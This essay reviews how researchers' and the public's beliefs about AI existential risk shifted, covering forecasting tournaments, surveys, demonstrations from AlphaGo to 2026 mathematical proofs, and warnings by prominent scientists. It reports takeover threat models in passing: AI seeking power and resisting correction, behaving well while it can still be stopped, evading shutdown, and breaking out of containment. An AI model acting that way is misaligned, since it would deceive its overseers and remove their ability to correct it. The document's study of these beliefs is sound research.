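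In 2008 and 2009, Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of leading researchers on the field's long-term future, which met at Asilomar in California. The members discussed an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control, and were on the whole sceptical of both. They wanted more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, but also suggested telling the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely. Senior people in the field had therefore heard the concern five years before Bostrom's book on it, and were largely unpersuaded.

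Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was the fullest statement of the argument up to then. Bostrom argued, among other things, that a system with bad goals might behave well while people could still stop it, so good behaviour in testing would prove little. The book impressed some famous readers outside AI research, including Elon Musk. Its effect on AI researchers is hard to measure, because nobody had asked them comparable questions beforehand. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked AAAI's fellows when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, about two thirds put it more than 25 years away, and a quarter said never. The book had evidently not made the subject feel urgent to the field's senior members, though someone who expects superintelligence in 40 years can still think it dangerous.

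### The core argument

Stripped down, the argument has four premises:

1. People will build AI systems that are far more capable than humans and that pursue goals.
2. Nobody will know how to make sure those goals are the intended ones.
3. A system with almost any unintended goal will have reasons to gain power and resist correction (instrumental convergence).
4. A system that much more capable than people will succeed.

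Anyone who accepts all four premises should expect people to lose control permanently, and possibly to die out. In practice, people assign each premise a probability, so someone can find each one plausible and still arrive at a low combined probability, as Carlsmith did in 2022.

In 2009 the first premise was the main point of dispute. By 2023 it no longer was, at least among the sceptics whom Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The sceptics mostly doubted the third premise. They agreed that an AI could come to seek power, but saw no compelling reason to think it likely, and pointed out that the case for it was theoretical. Many also doubted the fourth, because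 killing everybody is hard and because people would react to early signs of harm.

Machine-learning researchers are more divided. Of the 111 experts in Field's survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Only 27% thought existing methods could produce it, so the first premise was still in doubt for many of them.

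### Four months of discussion, then eight weeks

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, was the first large test of whether AI specialists and superforecasters could argue each other into agreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers rewarded participants for sharing their best arguments, but after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views. At the end, the median AI specialist put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at 2.13%. Their estimates of extinction also stayed far apart.

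Readers of the results reasonably objected that the superforecasters might not have heard the case for AI extinction risk properly. The tournament also covered nuclear war, pandemics and many other topics, the discussion dwindled, and some of the "AI experts" may never have encountered the arguments for AI extinction before.

So in April and May 2023 Rosenberg and colleagues ran a smaller, more intense version, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder. The sceptics read a long series of essays on the stakes of advanced AI, and most attended question sessions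 with specialists, including one from DeepMind. Moderators hosted about 35 video calls, each an hour long, in which one sceptic and one concerned participant had to summarise each other's views. Everyone also argued on a private forum.

Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years:

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
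|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean after | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range after | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' mean estimate fell while their median rose, so it would be a stretch to say they became more worried. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the reasons they gave are weak evidence that the sceptics persuaded them. Three of the six credited events outside the project. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to take the risk seriously. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly for that reason. Only one of the six cited a better understanding of a fact at issue, how often other species died out after humans appeared.

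Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the stalemate. In a survey at the end, each side's summary of the other's best arguments mostly matched what the other side had written, although some participants thought their opponents had misunderstood them. But the sceptics were unusually hard to persuade, because the organisers had chosen them from people who had already been through the tournament and whose estimates had stayed below 1%. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how an undecided researcher would respond to 80 hours of the same material.

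### Where the disagreement lay

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that ought to change people's estimates for 2100. The question that was best at bringing opponents together was whether the evaluation group METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild.

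Even that question would settle little. In the pair that Rosenberg and colleagues use as their typical case, the sceptic starts at 0.2% and would hardly move either way. The concerned participant starts at 22.9% and would go to 30.5% on a yes and 19.4% on a no. A yes would therefore widen the gap between them to about 30 points, and a no would narrow it to about 19. The researchers combined the pair's own forecasts into a 22% chance of a yes, which makes the expected gap

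$$0.22 \times 30.3 + 0.78 \times 19.2 \approx 21.6 \text{ points}$$

The gap began at 22.7 points, so the answer should narrow it by about one point. Both participants thought a yes was unlikely, so most of the narrowing would come from the concerned participant becoming less worried after a no.

The longer-term questions were more revealing. These are the two groups' median answers:

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
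|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or leaves people with very low well-being, before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| The same, within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was more than 150 times the sceptics'. Dropping the requirement that nearly everybody dies cuts the ratio to 32, so the difficulty of killing the last few people accounts for a good part of the difference. Adding outcomes such as very low well-being cuts the ratio below five. In percentage points, though, the gap shrinks only when the deadline moves from 2100 to a thousand years out. The sceptics thought AI might well go terribly wrong, but much later. They expected a long tail of tasks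 that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and slow or limited deployment.

This reflected different starting points. Sceptics tended to list the things that would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed the things that would all have to go right for it to survive. If there are five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, all five happen only about 3% of the time. A person who thinks catastrophe needs all five will therefore put the risk at about 3%, and a person who thinks survival needs all five will put it at about 97%. More discussion of any single step won't settle which list is right.

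Each side also trusted its own kind of expert. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether, by 2030, the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the risk at 5% or more. If that happened, the median sceptic would raise their own estimate to 1%. The most informative question for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's estimate would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues think people were treating a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, more than simply following the crowd. Either way, people who reject an argument from an opponent may accept it later from a colleague.

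Both sides thought a mathematical breakthrough by AI would reveal almost nothing about whether AI will kill people. Participants estimated the chance that by 2030 AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list of 1900, or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median sceptic put it at 20% and the median concerned participant at 10%. If it happened, the median sceptic expected to put the risk from AI at 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the median concerned participant expected to put it at 20% instead of about 24%. These were ten-minute forecasts, so the exact figures mean little.

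Participants weren't especially good at predicting what would change their minds, though. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, but some of them changed their estimates a lot in those same weeks because policymakers had started paying attention.

### What events have settled

The METR question stays open until the end of 2030 and requires three abilities together, so a single alarming incident would not settle it.

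The original tournament's shorter-run questions have begun to close. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 now have answers, and both groups had underestimated AI. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which domain experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an earlier forecasting experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, which had a similar result. Machine-learning researchers and superforecasters were both too cautious at first, and by the second year the researchers had improved while the superforecasters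 were still guessing low.

The sceptics were wrong about the speed of AI progress, but over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, they were about as accurate as the worried group. A participant's accuracy had essentially no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. These forecasts don't show whether the sceptics were also wrong about what AI will do with its abilities.

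### Interviews, readings and votes

In early 2022 Vael Gates, then at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers, presented the standard arguments about AI risk and asked what they thought. When Gates followed up months later, about half of those who replied said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and about 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. This is the most encouraging result on persuading researchers through conversation, and one of the very few measured after a delay. However, the researchers were reporting on themselves to the person who had made the arguments, and the effects they reported could have been small.

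The kind of argument matters too. Gates and Collin Burns gave short readings to 28 machine-learning researchers, who preferred technical pieces by people in their own field to philosophical ones. Steinhardt's essays ranked first and Carlsmith's report near the bottom, even though Carlsmith's is among the most careful statements of the case. Field likewise found that an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher and textbook author, was the best received of four texts. With only 28 participants, Gates and Burns's study is a pilot, and researchers may like a text without changing their minds.

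Presenting counterarguments alongside an argument may cancel much of its effect. In 2024 AI Impacts wrote up ten arguments that AI is an existential risk and ran what it called a casual survey on them. In the main round, about 500 members of the American public each read one argument without counterarguments. Roughly a fifth raised their estimate of the risk, 15% lowered it and the rest did not change it. In a much smaller early round that listed counterarguments below the argument, about three times as many people lowered their estimate as raised it, often while calling the argument fairly compelling.

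A live debate gave a similar result. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. About two thirds of the audience agreed with Bengio and Tegmark beforehand, and the share was three or four points lower afterwards. A shift that small in one audience could easily be noise, but two hours of argument between some of the best-known advocates on each side didn't move the audience much in either direction.

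### The scenarios and books of 2025

*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, tells the story of an AI takeover month by month instead of arguing from premises. That format ought to suit people who distrust abstract reasoning. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said in an interview that May that he had read it. But nobody seems to have measured readers' views before and after, and Vance's remark does not show that it changed his mind.

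Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has slightly better evidence, although it concerns people who came to hear about the book, not people who read it. At the Harvard event in March 2026, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes and then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a physicist at the university, for about 35. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 raised their estimate of existential risk, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer twice. Kestin and Soares broke the changes down by how much people had already heard or read about the arguments:

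| Prior exposure | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The ten "experts" had rated their own exposure to the arguments, so they weren't necessarily AI researchers, and only two of them changed their views. The pattern across the whole table is more reliable. It fits the idea that an argument persuades people most the first time they hear it, though a explanation less favorable to the arguments is that the better-read people already knew the counterarguments. Nobody asked the audience again a month later, so the newcomers' 12-point shift may have faded.

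At the start, audience members who knew a great deal about the arguments were no more worried than those who knew a little. If exposure to the arguments steadily made people more concerned, the better-read members should have started with higher estimates. But the audience was self-selected. People who knew little about the subject and weren't worried had little reason to spend an evening on it, and their absence could hide a real link between knowledge and concern.

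### Does unfamiliarity cause low concern?

Field's survey is the best-known evidence that researchers would worry more if they knew the arguments. Only 21% of the experts knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term, which is too low. People who knew the safety literature better were less likely to dismiss the risk. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

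Causation could just as well run the other way. Researchers who think the subject is silly won't read about it, and worried ones may take jobs in AI safety and learn the terms there. The correlations are also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Safety researchers, who made up 9% of the sample, knew the terms and overwhelmingly rejected that belief. They could produce much of the correlation even if nobody changed their mind after learning a term.

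Field also ran an experiment in which participants read one of four randomly assigned passages: Russell on alignment, an older warning by the technologist Bill Joy about technology in general, a dramatic near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose a little, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people remained by that stage, about 22 per passage, so only a large effect would have been detectable. Participants also read for just five minutes, which is a poor test of how knowing the literature affects concern.

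The adversarial collaboration gave participants far more exposure to the arguments. The organisers judged that its sceptics could summarise the arguments much as their opponents did, yet the sceptics' estimates stayed near 0.1%, so unfamiliarity can't have kept them low. It may well be part of the reason for low estimates among people who have never considered the question, as at Harvard. The established researchers in Field's sample probably include both informed sceptics and people new to the question. About half of the sample already agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is most of what "instrumental convergence" means, so some evidently knew the idea but not the term. Teaching them the term would probably change fewer minds than the correlation suggests.

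## Demonstrations of what AI can do

Surprising AI results have repeatedly led people to expect advanced AI sooner, but there is much less evidence that they changed anyone's view of how dangerous it would be. Most of the people who became more worried after a result had already thought advanced AI would be dangerous. The mathematical results of 2026 are the hardest test of this pattern, because some of the people they impressed had paid little attention to AI risk before.

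### How a surprise becomes a worry

When an AI system does something that people expected much later, they conclude that progress is faster than they thought and expect advanced AI sooner. Whether they also become more worried depends on what they think advanced AI would do, and winning a game or proving a theorem is weak evidence about that.

Take two invented researchers who each give a 20% chance that AI is on a fast track. On the fast track, they think, AI has a 30% chance of solving a famous open problem by 2026, and there is an 80% chance of advanced AI by 2040. On the slow track, the chances are 2% and 20%. Both researchers therefore start with a 32% chance of advanced AI by 2040. Then an AI solves the problem. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the fast track becomes

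$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.02} \approx 79\%$$

and their chance of advanced AI by 2040 rises to about 67%. Suppose one of them thinks that advanced AI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other thinks 0.1%. The first researcher's overall estimate of the risk goes from about 10% to 20%, and the second's from 0.03% to 0.07%. Both estimates have doubled, but only the first researcher has much more to worry about.

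A demonstration can also get people to start thinking about AI risk. Someone who had no opinion because the technology seemed centuries away may begin to form one, but what they conclude will still depend on arguments about how such systems would behave.

### AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one in Seoul. Lee had predicted that he would lose one game at most. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best earlier Go programs, told Wired that beating a top player might take another ten years. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* extended the recent rate of progress and gave a similar estimate, about five times as long as it actually took, even though Bostrom was known for worrying about AI.

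Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued at the time that AlphaGo was less of a leap than it looked, given how much more computing power it used than earlier programs.

AlphaGo added to the worries of people who already feared advanced AI. When DeepMind published the program's earlier win over the European champion in January 2016, Yudkowsky wrote that it was a sign that little time might remain, which the chess computer Deep Blue had not been. But in October 2016 a White House report on the future of AI concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". Müller and Bostrom had polled AI researchers before AlphaGo, but they set a lower bar for high-level machine intelligence than later surveys did, so comparing the surveys can't show how AlphaGo affected the field as a whole.

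In China, AlphaGo seems to have prompted ambition more than alarm. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, called it China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into a space race. The New York Times reported that two professors who had advised the government on AI also compared AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol to Sputnik. In July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

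The dates are consistent with AlphaGo having prompted China's AI plan, but also with other explanations. China already had an industrial strategy that favoured advanced technology, and the White House had just published its own AI plans. AlphaGo more likely raised the priority of an existing policy than created a new one. The Chinese plan also addressed risks, calling for AI to stay safe and controllable. Officials in both countries could have learned the same thing about how fast AI was improving, but their responses depended on their existing goals.

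### GPT-2, GPT-3 and a forecasting contest

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of mostly coherent text. The company released only a small version at first, saying that people might use the full one to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It then released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics such as the machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and hype while making its work harder to reproduce. The dispute was about misuse by people, and GPT-2's ability to write passable news stories gave little reason to expect a loss of control. But the episode made some researchers more likely to treat later warnings from AI companies as marketing.

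GPT-3, which followed in May 2020, had over a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-2. It could often do a new task, such as translation or simple arithmetic, after seeing a few examples in its prompt. This impressed people who suspected that making models bigger might be enough to reach advanced AI. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the hype about GPT-3 was "way too much", and two years later a large majority of specialists in Michael and colleagues' survey were still sceptical about scaling.

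The clearest early test of expectations, though far less publicized, began in 2021, when Steinhardt paid skilled forecasters to predict scores on several AI benchmarks. One of them, MATH, consists of 12,500 competition problems. A computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics had scored about 40% on it, and the best model at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and 52% by 2025. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% in June 2022, so AI made roughly four years of expected progress in one. Progress was slower than forecast on another benchmark, which tested whether image classifiers could withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. Together these results were bad news for anyone worried about AI risk, because capabilities were improving faster than expected and reliability more slowly.

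AI Impacts was surveying AI researchers in 2022 when Google announced Minerva. The date by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance was only one year earlier than in the 2016 survey. The large, carefully recorded forecasting error that Minerva revealed had no visible effect on what the field expected, though many respondents had probably answered before the announcement or never heard of it.

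### ChatGPT and GPT-4

ChatGPT was a modest technical step. OpenAI built it by fine-tuning a model from its GPT-3.5 series, and developers had been able to use similar models for months. Yann LeCun said it was nothing revolutionary. Yet analysts at the bank UBS estimated it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release.

ChatGPT changed minds partly because people could try it themselves. A score of 50.3% on the MATH benchmark means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the problems are or what earlier models scored. Anyone can judge whether a machine has understood their question, and people could ask ChatGPT about their own job, town or poem, where they would notice a canned answer. It was also free and needed no programming. In January 2023 Ted Lieu, a US congressman with a computer science degree, introduced a resolution on AI that he had asked ChatGPT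 to write.

ChatGPT's release was close to a natural experiment, because access and publicity increased enormously while the underlying ability barely changed. People outside the field reacted far more strongly than they had to GPT-3 or Minerva, so for non-specialists, much of the effect must have come from seeing what AI could already do.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was a bigger technical advance. OpenAI reported that it scored in about the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored in about the bottom 10%. Microsoft researchers with early access called their paper on it *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Specialists' timelines shortened over this period, but their median estimate of the risk did not change.

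The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter is one of the better-documented individual cases. In 2023 he said that the new models had overturned some of his core beliefs and that AI might soon leave humanity far behind. But he was already afraid of AI. Melanie Mitchell's 2019 book on the subject opens with him telling Google engineers, years earlier, that he was terrified of what they might achieve. He had long thought that success would be dreadful, though largely because it would cheapen human creativity, and by 2023 he thought it was close. Hinton and Bengio, who also became much more worried that year, are more difficult cases.

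### The mathematics of 2025 and 2026

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest tier came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, the technology outlet QbitAI reported.

AI also began solving problems that no person had solved. In September 2026 an OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a $1 million prize. Building on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, the model proved that a smoothly flowing fluid under a smooth external force can develop a singularity in finite time. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 more results. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes one of them, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which deals with which optimisation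 problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving it for as long as he had known her. She said that the proof read as if someone on psychedelics had written it and that there was a lot to learn "from the aliens".

Six weeks later, someone at a dinner asked Aaronson whether AI was still several years away from proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. He advised against being sure. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that he woke the next morning to the news that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove a more general version. The proof came with 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

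Todd compares several forecasts with what happened:

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, August 2025) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, August 2025) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (AI researchers' median, December 2024) | September 2026 |

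The 2054 figure comes from AI Impacts' fourth survey, apparently put online only in September 2026. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences took part, and their median estimate was 28 years too late. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027, partly from a belief that solving hard problems with known answers was quite different from having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who expected it, and said so in July 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called that forecast "pure fantasy".

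Todd attributes some of the errors to forecasters reading progress on the wrong scale. On a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. A forecaster who sees a score rise by two points and expects two more next time will underestimate progress by more each year. Many forecasters also waited to see whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Most did correctly expect no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026.

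### Changes of mind about dates

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in November 2026 that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Current AI does best where it can check its answers, try again endlessly and combine ideas from distant fields. Critics such as the philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that AI showed little sign of asking deep new questions. Patel accepts this but argues that it matters less in AI research, where a company mainly wants a method that makes training cheaper or models smarter, and doesn't need to know why it works.

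Patel also cites evidence from inside the companies, including METR's finding that progress at Anthropic on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier. So his change of mind had several causes, even though he ties it to mathematics. He announced a change in when he expects superintelligence, which isn't the same as a higher estimate of the danger.

Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind had seen the same results and still gave a median of 2040 for full automation. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a feedback loop in which better AI makes better use of a fixed stock of computer chips and data to produce still better AI, over many rounds. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that this leads to AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, because he thinks the evidence for such a long run of improvement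 is too thin. Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Solving a Millennium problem can't settle this, since both already agree that AI is good at mathematics. Mathematical results also don't bear on another of their disagreements, about how well very powerful AI would treat people.

The forecaster Robert de Neufville had doubted that language models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, so he questioned whether they were the right tool for forecasting. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he writes that their solutions to important open problems had removed that doubt.

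The same pattern appears among people who were already very worried, such as Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. In April 2023 he gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano now gives a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can, and a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow a government will exist within a year. In 2023 he gave only about a 15% chance that AI of comparable power would exist by 2030. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but his timeline seems to have changed far more than his view of the danger.

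### Changes of mind about risk

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes the strongest claim that events changed his view of the risk. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years earlier he and sceptical colleagues would have asked to be woken when AI agents broke out of containment and when AI solved a Millennium problem. Both have now happened. He describes AlphaGo as the "first rumblings" and concludes that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation and that he himself was wrong.

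That sceptical position included a condition for changing it, so changing it when the condition was met is reasonable. The condition covers both mathematics and systems escaping human control, and the second is much better evidence of danger. Aaronson had also joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on AI safety, so he was not new to the subject in 2026. He reports a change in how important he thinks AI is, but gives no probability of catastrophe before or after.

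On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president of their "extreme concern" about the pace of AI. *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) argues that mathematicians can see independently of the companies that the speed of development is very worrying. They are good judges of how hard the problems were, and therefore of how quickly AI has improved, but their training gives them less of an advantage in predicting what a more capable system would do. The letter doesn't record what the signatories believed before, though Terence Tao, who supported it, seems to have become more worried. *Two dire warnings* (Marcus, 2026) reports that he was optimistic in 2024 about a future shared with such machines.

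Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had an unusually close view of what AI could do in mathematics because he sat on the group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI to release its 372 results. Until recently he worried more about climate change, and in January 2025 his main argument against extinction risk was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) now takes the possibility seriously but is too uncertain to defend a particular view. He describes being prompted to reconsider by a colleague's invitation to join a scientific advisory panel, the more disturbing details of the Hugging Face break-in, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which a mathematician gave him at a conference dinner and he finished within a day.

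The colleague was Jacob Tsimerman, who announced when he received a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026 that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. He said he saw little future for the kind of research he enjoyed and feared that AI could kill everyone. He had this fear before the Navier–Stokes proof. In July 2025, over a year before that proof, he and Andrew Critch had written a paper classifying the ways AI might cause extinction. AI's progress in mathematics may have made it easier for him to leave his field. If so, it influenced Gowers indirectly, through his friend's decision.

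Many other mathematicians were alarmed about what AI would do to mathematics. Twenty-five Fields medallists, not including Gowers, signed a declaration complaining of a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their discipline (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes grief and anger in the profession. It would be a mistake to count all of these people as having become worried about AI risk, because someone can grieve for their profession and still think it absurd that AI could cause human extinction.

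The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts the demonstrations and agrees that models are superhuman at mathematics, but he rejects the fear. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026), he considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, and expects human bottlenecks and the models' weak intuition and creativity to slow AI's improvement of itself. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had expected to react in much the same way to a result this significant, but nobody seems to have asked them again since it happened.

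### Publicity and commercial interest

Nearly all of these demonstrations came from companies that gained from the attention. DeepMind staged AlphaGo's match as a televised contest for a $1 million prize, and the Microsoft researchers who saw sparks of AGI in GPT-4 worked for OpenAI's biggest investor. OpenAI spent at least $15 million on computing for the Navier–Stokes problem, by Aaronson's estimate, and had no interest in collecting the $1 million prize. Patel describes hundreds of important results as side projects used to "hype up" future models. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, which is related to the P versus NP problem, and OpenAI released its own later that day (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

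A computer can check a Lean proof even when the company that announces it has a commercial motive, so the mathematical results are better evidence than many of the companies' earlier claims. GPT-4's bar exam result, for example, looked less impressive after Eric Martínez compared it with a more typical group of test takers and placed it below the 69th percentile. But companies still choose which successes to announce and when, and outsiders rarely learn how many problems a model failed to solve. Anyone who treats the announced results as a fair sample will overestimate how capable the systems are in general.

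Publicity makes it especially hard to tell what the Navier–Stokes proof changed. The proof became public in the same week that Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety, and Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast on the day of the resignation. Lambert thinks that the proof and the Hugging Face break-in had prepared people to take the resignation seriously. That is plausible, but Aaronson's essay and the Royal Society letter both appeared about a week after the resignation, when the news was full of talk about extinction. We therefore can't tell from their timing how much was due to the proof and how much to the coverage.

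## Scientists and executives who spoke out

In 2014 and 2015, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates drew a lot of press coverage and some research money to AI risk, but many AI researchers dismissed them as outsiders. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio couldn't be dismissed that way when they said in 2023 that they had changed their minds about the risk, because they had done much to develop the method behind modern AI. Yet AI researchers surveyed a few months later were no more worried on average than the year before. Nobody seems to have measured how much either man influenced officials.

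### How a respected name could change minds

Few people can judge for themselves whether a future AI would seek power, so most have to rely on somebody who seems able to. How much a warning should count depends on how surprising it is. Suppose a legislator gives a 5% chance that AI risk is serious. She thinks that a leading AI scientist would publicly turn against his life's work with a probability of 20% if the risk were serious, and 4% if it weren't. If one does so, her estimate should rise to

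$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.2}{0.05 \times 0.2 + 0.95 \times 0.04} \approx 21\%$$

For a celebrity who often makes dramatic predictions, the two probabilities might be 20% and 15%, and the same warning should raise her estimate to only about 7%. If testimony works like this, it should persuade outsiders more than experts, who can assess the arguments themselves, and an equally qualified sceptic should undo some of the effect.

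A warning can also make a view safe to voice. In that case, colleagues who were already worried would begin to say so, but their answers to anonymous surveys would stay about the same. The speaker's standing within the profession would matter most, because people fear ridicule from their colleagues.

Or the speaker may simply be famous. Journalists reported what Hawking said about almost anything, and billionaires can pay for research themselves. Press coverage and donations would then increase even if the warning convinced no one, and the coverage would probably fade.

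### Hawking, Musk and Gates

Hawking said in December 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Musk called AI perhaps the biggest existential threat to humanity, and in January 2015 Gates wrote on Reddit that he didn't understand why some people weren't concerned. Gates also said that month that he didn't want to stop or slow AI research, so he was less alarmed than some headlines implied. The Stream's *The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence* argued that an old fear carried new weight when a famous cosmologist and two technology entrepreneurs voiced it.

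Many commentators replied that these men didn't know the field. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) made the point in its title. In Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), Ramez Naam, who had worked with Gates at Microsoft, noted that none of the three was an AI researcher. Naam quoted Oren Etzioni, who thought people who feared AI were confusing intelligence with autonomy.

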